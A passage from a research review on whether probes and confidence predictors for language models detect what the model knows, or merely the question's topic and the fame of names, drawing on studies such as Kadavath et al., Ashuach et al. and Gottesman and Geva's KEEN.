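**Within-topic averages** are the most direct remedy. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested confidence scores on a benchmark with four parts that differ in difficulty and in their mix of audio and images. When one model was asked how likely its answer was to be right, its stated confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the paper's own method. Averaging the AUROCs of the four parts instead gave 0.66 for both methods. The model's stated confidence was higher on the parts where it did better, which had raised the pooled AUROC.

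The result depends on how narrow the topics are. Geography includes both capital cities and small towns, so a predictor could do well within geography just by telling the two apart. Narrower topics reduce this problem but leave fewer errors in each, which makes the scores noisier.

Some of the transfer results already come close to measuring prediction within a single topic. Cencerrado and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for questions about towns, so their probe could not raise that AUROC by giving towns higher scores than birth years. The arithmetic score for P(IK) pools many types of question, so it could be raised by giving some types higher scores than others.

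Holding out topics prevents a predictor from memorising how often the model succeeds on each test topic, but the predictor can still learn general signs of difficulty and use them to rank the new topics. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found this with coding agents, holding out individual tasks rather than topics. Although no task appeared in both the training and the test data, their predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 after five turns of a run, but only 0.543 when they compared runs by the same model on the same task. A test on several held-out topics therefore still needs within-topic scores.

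**Matched base rates** remove the advantage of knowing the topic by making the model's success rate the same in each one. In the invented example, dropping 600 of the right geography answers and 600 of the wrong sport answers leaves 200 right and 200 wrong in each topic, and the topic-only predictor's AUROC falls to 0.50. But this discards 60% of the questions, and another model would need a different selection. It also does not fully correct for scores that are too low in one topic. The predictor with low geography scores ranks answers perfectly within each topic, but its AUROC would rise only from 0.36 to 0.75.

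Replacing each score with its rank within the topic deals with that problem. When Movahhedrad and colleagues did this for their four datasets, all 66 reversals disappeared. But ranks also discard correct information about which topics are harder.

**Question-only baselines** do not need topic labels or repeated attempts. Researchers train an assessor alongside the main predictor and report how much the predictor adds to it. In another experiment, Bulut built a baseline from each MATH problem's subject, its official difficulty level, five simple measures of its text and the identity of the model. Its AUROC was 0.83, which rose to 0.85 after adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning. With only 33 test cases, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

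Comparing the main predictor with a baseline as weak as prompt length makes it look better than it is. Ashuach and colleagues use a stricter control, a probe on a different model's hidden states.

These remedies address different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The best evidence that a predictor detects knowledge would come from testing it on a topic absent from its training data, where the language model makes enough errors for a reliable within-topic AUROC, and comparing it with a strong baseline that uses only the question.

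### When knowing the topic is enough

A predictor that has learned a model's weak topics has learned something true and useful about the model. In the invented example, a system could look up the answer to every sport question and let the model answer the geography questions unaided. The error rate on the questions the model answers unaided would then fall from 50% to 20%, even though the predictor cannot rank any two questions on the same topic.

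For that use, the pooled AUROC is more relevant. Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend it when a system compares scores across topics, and recommend within-topic averages when it compares scores only within each topic. But a pooled AUROC applies only to the mix of topics it was measured on. If nine in ten questions were about geography, the topic-only predictor's AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.64, and it would be 0.50 if all the questions were about geography.

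Differences between questions are also useful for deciding where to use computing power. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how strongly reasoning models favour particular next tokens. This measure was better at identifying questions that a model tends to get right than at picking the right answers from several attempts at the same question. They used its value early in a response to decide how many attempts to generate, and its value near the end to weight the attempts' votes. Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 attempts, this method used 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%.

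Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents under a fixed token budget. Choosing tasks by estimated difficulty solved more of them than stopping runs that seemed likely to fail. Stopping runs early helped only when the predictor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Topic information can also help a system choose between models, since they may be weak on different topics.

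Topic information is much less useful in a service that covers a single field. A medical assistant needs a predictor that identifies which medical questions the model will get wrong, and one that only recognises that a question is medical gives them all the same score. A high score that comes from recognising topics is also poor evidence that a predictor detects what the model knows.

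## Does the predictor read the question or the model?

Researchers test whether a predictor depends on the target model's hidden states by training it on a substitute, such as another model's hidden states or the output of a small text encoder. They still use the target model's grades as labels. If the predictor works as well with the substitute, it did not need the target model's hidden states.

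If a model knows more about football than about opera, a predictor trained on its graded answers could learn that pattern and apply it using only the question's text. The predictor needs the model's hidden states only for information about how the model responds to a particular question, such as whether it has recalled the fact.

### Two models trained on different text

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, the other on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger set of lower-quality web pages. The researchers trained a P(IK) predictor for each model on its own TriviaQA results, then looked at the test questions that only one of the models got right.

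| Test questions | Mean score from A's predictor | Mean score from B's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each predictor gave higher average scores to the questions its own model got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If both predictors measured only how hard a question is for models in general, they would give the same group of questions the higher average. The differences are small, and the scores for the two groups overlap heavily.

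This result does not show that the predictors used the hidden states. For example, the model trained on more web pages may know more about celebrities, and a predictor trained on its grades could learn to favour questions about them based on wording alone.

Swapping the starting models deals with that problem. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned both A and B to predict A's results, then did the same for B's results. The two predictors for each model's results therefore learned from the same labels.

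| Predictor built from | AUROC on A's results | AUROC on B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Starting from the target model made almost no difference for A and added 0.026 for B. B may be a better starting point for any target. If this general advantage (g) and the advantage of starting from the target model (s) add together and are the same size for both targets, then s − g = 0.0002 and s + g = 0.0257, so each is about 0.013. This is a rough estimate from a single pair of models. A predictor built from the other model still reached at least 0.846, so on trivia, another model with access to the grades can do nearly as well as P(IK).

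### A small encoder in place of the model

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a much simpler substitute. They converted each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a text encoder, and trained a classifier on the vectors to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its vectors distinguish a question about football from one about opera, but the version they used has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to hold many facts. They treat the classifier's AUROC as the question-side part of a probe's AUROC and attribute the rest to model-side information.

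The tests used ParaRel, which covers 31 kinds of fact, and Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions. They also included harder versions, in which the test topics did not appear in the training data.

| Test set | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
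| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, the same with new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |

(The paper gives 0.085 for the difference on all Mintaka questions, which does not match its own scores.)

The encoder did so well on familiar ParaRel topics because Llama's success rate was close to 0% or 100% for many kinds of fact. Faulty grading probably contributed. For example, the dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor could learn that answers about people's fields of work are often marked wrong. Mintaka's questions include enough detail to have only one answer, but Llama's success rate varied with the form of the question. It got 73% of the yes/no questions right and 40% of those with numerical answers.

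On new ParaRel topics, the encoder was not much better than guessing, while the probe still reached 0.703. The probe had therefore learned something transferable that the encoder had missed. Seo and colleagues also conclude that removing question-side shortcuts makes predictors use more model-side information, because the difference between probe and encoder grew. That difference doubled on ParaRel but hardly changed on Mintaka.

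The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the two contributions add up:

AUROC(question and model) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model)

AUROC does not behave this way because it cannot exceed 1 and a useless source of information scores 0.5, not 0. A gain of 0.06 is also harder to achieve from 0.83 than from 0.58.

A different assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the two kinds of information are independent, and that each produces bell-shaped scores with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If the average scores for right and wrong answers are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best combination of the two sources then has

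d² = d(question)² + d(model)²

Under this assumption, the ParaRel figures imply that model-side information alone would have an AUROC of 0.78 on familiar topics and 0.69 on new ones, so its contribution shrank when the topics changed instead of doubling. Real scores will not fit the formula exactly, but the example shows that subtracting one AUROC from another cannot establish whether that contribution grew or shrank.

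The encoder may also miss a lot of question-side information. It is probably too small to have learned which physicists are famous, although almost any large language model would have. Subtraction counts that knowledge as Llama's awareness of itself. The encoder's failure on new topics shows only that what it learned from the old topics did not transfer. A classifier trained on the new topics might find much useful information in the questions.

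A simpler predictor in the same paper gives better evidence of model-side information. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. That average is a single number, so it can hold little information about the question's topic. On ParaRel, its AUROC was 0.692 on familiar topics and 0.731 on new ones, where the probe scored 0.703. On new topics in Mintaka, it scored 0.755 and the probe 0.728. It also beat the probe on new topics in both datasets with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The probe had access to thousands of numbers, which gave it more opportunity to learn patterns specific to the training topics.

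### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues used much stronger substitutes. For each of three target models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), they compared a probe on the target's own hidden states with probes on the other two models and on an eight-billion-parameter embedding model. They trained every probe on the target's grades, using every fifth layer, and averaged the AUROCs.

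On the full test sets, the target model's own hidden states gave no clear advantage. Gemma was a partial exception, with a lead of about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best substitute for predicting the other two models, so they may be more informative in general.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model's hidden states record only whether that model has recalled the fact, each model recalls half the facts, and Llama and Gemma agree on 80% of questions. A probe on Llama's hidden states would predict Llama's success perfectly. A probe on Gemma's would predict Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.80, even though Gemma's hidden states contain nothing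 about Llama. Real hidden states also contain information about general difficulty, which would bring the two probes' scores even closer.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For TriviaQA, this left 1,588 to 2,320 of 10,000 questions, depending on the pair of models. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe on Gemma could then have learned that Llama fails wherever Gemma succeeds.

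The table shows how much better the target's own hidden states did than those of the best other model on these questions. The results come from a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and a substitute. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and here the models had to answer them without the supporting documents.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
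|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. The paper describes the advantage on facts as about 5%, meaning that the target's own hidden states closed about 5% of the distance between the best substitute's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For example, if the substitute scored 0.50, the target's own hidden states would score 0.525.

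Calculated from the paper's percentages, the AUROCs of probes on a model's own hidden states were about 0.53 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5 on the disputed TriviaQA questions. Their advantage therefore mostly means that they do slightly better than chance where the substitute does no better than chance or only a little better. At the best layer for each probe, the lead on TriviaQA grew to between 0.03 and 0.08 for these three models, but their AUROCs were still below 0.6.

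The test also exaggerates the value of a model's own hidden states. In the extreme example, Gemma's recall is the opposite of Llama's on every disputed question, so the probe on Gemma would have an AUROC of 0. Its deficit would grow from 0.2 on all questions to 1 on the disputed ones. The test is sensitive to model-side information, but it does not measure how much that information helps on ordinary questions.

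Disputed questions also tend to be hard, borderline cases, which probes on a model's own hidden states might handle better for reasons unrelated to recall. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the substitutes lost more. They do not test that assumption, and the reversed signal from the other model could explain the larger loss. But the other model's hidden states can only mislead a probe in this way if they contain information about that model's own success. The results therefore still suggest that model-side information exists, even if the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

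The layers where the advantage appears fit this reading. On factual questions, it was near zero in early layers, became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the layers probed, and grew towards the end. The researchers connect this to how the model retrieves facts from memory, which other work places in the middle layers.

In a test that used only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Some of this remaining performance may come from information about the model, since models differ in how much they have learned about a given name.

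On mathematics, the lack of an advantage is most convincing for MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, compared with only 142 to 216 on GSM1K. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted a model's failures on competition problems better than human difficulty scores did. This does not contradict the lack of an advantage, because problems can be hard for language models in ways that they are not for students, and another language model's hidden states could reveal this.

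### One predictor for many models

If a model has no special access to its own chances of success, another model should be able to judge them equally well. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) gives an early example, in which Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at telling which of Llama 2's completed answers were right.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Qwen also knows more of the material, so it can more often tell that an answer is wrong.

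Hiding the answers removes most of that benefit. Llama then predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 69.0% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama gets about 66% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. Both predictors are so close to this constant guess that they have little room to differ. The comparison also used all the questions, so agreement between Llama and Qwen could have hidden a small advantage.

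Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, built from Qwen3 8B, on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model's answers. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers.

General difficulty explains only part of these gains. The combined predictor also had eight times as many graded answers to learn from as each single-model predictor, and it could read the answer it was judging. Without that answer, its lead in accuracy was about two percentage points. This comparison is closer to a test of the information in the question, and it suggests that the other models' records help identify questions that are hard for models in general.

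The combined predictor also needed little information about which model it was evaluating. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of single-model predictors.

The combined predictor, trained on MMLU, ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895). Its expected calibration error was higher (0.105 against 0.023), but recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. P(IK), which doesn't see any answers, showed a similar pattern when it moved from trivia to arithmetic.

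The version of *Generalized Correctness Models* published in 2026 makes a more limited claim. Its summary for general readers says models are no better at judging themselves "for several settings we test". That wording allows for a small advantage on questions where models disagree.

Experiments also conflict on a related ability, whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's responses, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. Neither experiment tested whether a model can predict if its answer will be correct.

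### Stated confidence in 20 models

The broadest negative result concerns models' assessments of their own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems from six benchmarks. They removed the passages from one of these, the reading test SQuAD, so that the models had to rely on memory.

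The analysis assumed that a model says "yes" when its underlying confidence passes a threshold, and that this threshold can differ between models. On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in this confidence. The models mostly ranked the questions in a similar order but differed in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it cannot, the first should do better on that question. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they match perfectly. The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Even these small effects disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

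On problems from MATH, the effect averaged 0.072 and did not disappear. But many reasoning models had solved the problem before giving their confidence that they could, so that confidence was a judgement about a finished solution rather than a prediction. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median was 0.129, and was not significant in other pairs.

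Moran and Whiting also found that the average confidence of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for its own confidence over 20 samples. For GPT-4o, the gap was much smaller, 0.751 against 0.731. An average over many models is a less noisy measure of difficulty, so it can predict better even if each model's own confidence contains information specific to that model. A fairer test would check whether adding a model's own confidence to the average improves the prediction.

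Another of their results is partly due to how they selected the questions. The shared confidence factor correlated at 0.591 with the shared performance factor on SQuAD, but the correlation fell to 0.230 after they removed questions on which nearly all models gave the same confidence judgement or had the same result. Removing extreme cases usually lowers a correlation, even when the underlying relationship has not changed.

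A model's stated confidence is weak evidence about its hidden states because they may contain information that the model does not use when reporting its confidence. In experiments by Cencerrado and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on trivia was useless, but a simple probe on its hidden states did well. A yes-or-no answer also discards any finer differences in confidence. In Moran and Whiting's data, a basic classifier using the question and counts of features such as hedging words in GPT-4o's reasoning predicted the model's success on MMLU with an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o's stated confidence.

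The reverse inference would be much safer. If a model's statements before it attempted a problem did track its individual strengths, its hidden states would have to contain information about those strengths, because the hidden states produce the statements.

### Familiar and distant topics

On ordinary test sets, the papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Using the target model's own hidden states instead of another large model's added about 0.013 to AUROC in a rough estimate from Kadavath and colleagues' swap, nothing clear in Ashuach and colleagues' full tests, and about a third of a percentage point of accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Seo and colleagues found much larger differences, but their substitute was a tiny encoder, so much of what they attribute to self-awareness may be general knowledge that any large model has.

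A newer experiment helps explain why results could change on unfamiliar topics. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, fine-tuned ten open models together with a linear probe. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict the probability it would give the correct option. The test topics were absent from the training data. The models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with this probability before training, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 after training.

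The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is correct. If a model gives 94% probability to a wrong answer and 2% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.02 but its consistency is 0.79.

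For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the trained predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high scores to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from separate specialties.

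Distance from the training data seems to matter more than the subject. When Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across individual questions, predictions also shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. The researchers suggest that a model learns how often it is right on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, and uses how settled its answer is on unfamiliar ones.

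This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that the probability of the first answer token still worked as a predictor on new topics, while the encoder's predictions got much worse. It also suggests why a probe trained on trivia might outperform a text-based assessor on towns and birth years. But a predictor that relies on consistency will miss errors that the model makes confidently. Other models may also answer the same questions consistently, and Yax and colleagues did not test whether a predictor built from another model could estimate the first model's consistency equally well.

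The transfer results lack the same comparison. Cencerrado and colleagues showed that a model's hidden states carry a more transferable signal than an embedding of the question does, but they did not test another language model's hidden states. Researchers could train one probe on the target model's hidden states and another on a second model's, using the same trivia grades, then test both on questions about towns and birth years. If the probes did equally well, the transferable signal would probably be how well known the names and facts are. If the target model's probe did better, especially where the models disagree, that would be much stronger evidence that it detects what the target model can recall.

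## From well-known to obscure facts

If a predictor trained on trivia mostly measures how familiar the names in a question are, it should be less accurate on obscure subjects. Recognising the name and knowing the fact usually go together for famous subjects, but less often for others. A model may have seen a footballer's name in hundreds of match reports, none of which mention his mother. It may have seen a minor actor's name only a few times, but once with a date of birth.

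Models' accuracy usually falls too. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The model answered 52% of questions correctly about people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and 5% about people with the least-viewed pages. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each group, a predictor based only on the group would have an AUROC of 0.79.

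### Measuring popularity

Most developers do not publish their models' training text, so researchers estimate how often a subject appears in it. Many use monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Others count the Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject, or the statements about it in Wikidata.

A few models have public training data, so researchers can count directly how often a name appears in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) searched all the training text of the open model OLMo for thousands of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. A few names appeared very often and most appeared rarely, which is the pattern that the term "long-tail facts" refers to. The researchers had to filter the aliases they searched for, because an alias such as "us" for the United States also matches the pronoun.

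All these methods measure the popularity of a subject, but a model needs to have seen the particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that knowledge depends on how many documents state that fact in a form the model can retrieve. For example, weather reports, sports results and timetables may all mention a town without giving the year it was founded. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that accuracy on questions about film directors, singers and basketball players' birthplaces depended more on how often the subject and the right answer appeared in the same Wikipedia article than on the popularity of either.

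Popularity also affects some models more than others. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its statements that were correct) rose from 0.37 for the least popular subjects to 0.48 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's precision fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.43.

### Recognising a name

Models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned set. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some directions that were active almost only on names the model knew, and others almost only on names it did not. One direction for known names responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to "Turquoise Submarine".

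A probe trained to predict correct answers could easily pick up such a direction. But Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. A model can therefore "know" a player and still get his birthplace wrong.

The researchers also looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. In a small Gemma chat model, the best one did so with an AUROC of 0.732 just before the answer. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So a predictor could be using a more general signal of uncertainty as well as name recognition.

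In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) shows that a model can recognize a name without being able to say reliably who the person is. Brzezinka asked four Polish language models to describe in one sentence each of 42 famous athletes and 42 real but obscure ones. Before the model answered, a linear probe could tell the famous names from the obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Yet the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, described only six of the 42 famous athletes acceptably in all five attempts, while the largest, with 11 billion, did so for 33.

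Brzezinka also trained probes to predict which of the famous athletes a model would describe correctly. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models or grading rules. These figures are rough because there were only 42 people and he reported the best layer each time, but they contrast sharply with the near-perfect recognition of famous names.

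### One score for each subject

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predict how much a model knows about a subject from the name alone. Their probe, KEEN, works in four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt "This document describes", followed by the name. KEEN takes the hidden state at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model.
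2. It rescales each number in these hidden states to lie between 0 and 1 across the subjects, then averages the three layers into one vector, z.
3. It multiplies z by a vector of learned weights and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, using the same formula as P(IK).
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the score and the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly.

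For example, the model Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for that name was 0.67. The full experiment used 3,472 subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each, from PopQA, a dataset of questions about subjects of varying popularity.

Across six models, the correlation between KEEN's scores and accuracy on new subjects was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. A second version of KEEN predicted what share of the claims in a model-written biography would be correct, with correlations of 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The version trained on short questions also predicted the accuracy of biographies, with correlations of about 0.6.

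The comparison with page views exaggerates KEEN's advantage. Gottesman and Geva used a correlation that measures how well a straight line fits, so the few subjects with enormous numbers of views can distort it. Taking the logarithm of the views reduces this problem. In a footnote, they report that the logarithm reached a correlation of 0.65 on Vicuna's biographies, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. KEEN stayed ahead in every other comparison, but they do not say by how much, or whether combining it with page views improves the prediction.

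Another experiment changed a model's training data while each subject's popularity stayed the same. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. Accuracy on those subjects rose by an average of 0.16 and KEEN's score by 0.18. Unlike page views, the score therefore responds to the model's own training. But the extra paragraphs also exposed the model to each subject's name more often, so the experiment does not show whether the score tracks recognition of the name or knowledge about the subject.

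The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, and KEEN often failed to detect this. The researchers picked out 85 subjects where this happened. Average accuracy on them had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while KEEN's score had risen slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by making the model's hidden states bypass its later layers. KEEN's score had reflected facts that the model still stored but had stopped giving as answers.

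KEEN's scores also cluster towards the middle. They tend to be too high for subjects on which the model has low accuracy, which would be a problem for a system that has to spot obscure subjects. KEEN gives every question about a subject the same score, so it cannot predict which ones the model will get wrong. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might estimate 55% accuracy on questions about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name his military academy.

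### Confident errors about famous people

Predictors that score individual questions can also reflect how famous the subject is rather than whether the model knows the answer. Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the birth-year questions that their trivia-trained probe scored highest and lowest for Mistral 7B. Among the questions the model answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actors Jim Carter and David Keith scored lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

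Cencerrado and colleagues say that high-scoring wrong answers often miss by only one or a few years, and take this as a sign that the probe measures confidence. But familiarity with the name or partial knowledge would produce the same pattern. A model that places Milne's birth in 1892 knows roughly when he lived, but the grading counts that answer as just as wrong as 1650. The paper lists only two people for each kind of extreme case, which is too few to choose between these explanations.

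Cheang and colleagues give a reason to expect confident errors about famous people. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived before he became president. That association can help a model answer some questions correctly, but it may also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu.

To find errors of this kind, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the person's name and measured how much its predicted answer changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated error otherwise. They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with page views for comparison.

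| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Some of this result comes from how they chose the associated errors, because they selected wrong answers that depended on the name as strongly as correct ones do. But they did not use the hidden states at the name itself to select these errors, and the probe on those states also did badly. Even a probe trained specifically to find associated errors could only partly separate them from correct answers.

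Adding more examples of the same kind may not help much. If a right answer and a wrong one come from nearly identical hidden states, no predictor that uses only those states can reliably tell them apart. A more flexible classifier than these probes might still improve on the 0.69.

The mix of errors also changes with fame. Among the most-viewed people, associated errors made up 14% of all Llama's answers and unassociated errors 34%. Among the least-viewed, the figures were 1% and 94%. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows how such a mix affects a predictor's overall score. If π is the share of errors that are associated, and the correct answers used for comparison stay the same, then

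AUROC = π × AUROC(associated) + (1 − π) × AUROC(unassociated)

With the figures for the probe at the end of the prompt, this calculation gives 0.86 for the most-viewed people and 0.93 for the least-viewed. That implies success should be harder to predict for famous people, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that each kind of error is equally easy to detect at every level of fame. Part of the 0.93 probably comes from comparing correct answers about famous people with errors about obscure ones. Among obscure people alone, the correct answers also involve unfamiliar names, so a probe that relies on familiarity would struggle to distinguish those answers from errors.

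Wrong answers can also be better known than the right ones. When Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo where basketball players were born, the cities it wrongly named had a median popularity of 186, measured by their number of Wikipedia language editions, compared with 75 for the correct cities. For film directors, the wrong names were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21. For films and songs, most of the models they tested gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that often appeared alongside the subject.

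Using popularity to adjust the models' confidence lowered their average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. But this correction needs the popularity of the answer the model has just given, so a correctness predictor cannot use it.

### Training on famous subjects and testing on obscure ones

A direct test would be to train a predictor only on popular subjects, apply it to obscure ones, and compute AUROC separately within narrow bands of popularity. The questions should all ask for the same type of fact, such as birth years, so that question type does not affect the result. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5 among obscure subjects, the predictor probably learned little beyond name recognition. If it stayed high and exceeded the AUROCs of both log popularity and a probe on another model's hidden states, that would be good evidence that the predictor detects whether the model can recall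 the fact.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a correctness predictor on well-known facts and tested it on obscure ones. Gottesman and Geva split their subjects at random, so the training and test sets both contained popular and obscure names. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) uses different subjects for training and testing, but deliberately gives both sets the same mix of popularity.

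*SpanUQ* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.953 on biographies of people with more than 100,000 page views a month and 0.937 on those of people with fewer than 10,000. But its detector evaluates text that the model has already written, and its training data included obscure people. The small drop shows that a detector can work well on obscure subjects if it was trained on similar ones, but it doesn't show that a detector trained only on famous people would work on obscure ones.

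The test would need many questions. If a model gets 5% of the obscure ones right, 1,000 questions yield only 50 correct answers, and an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.08.

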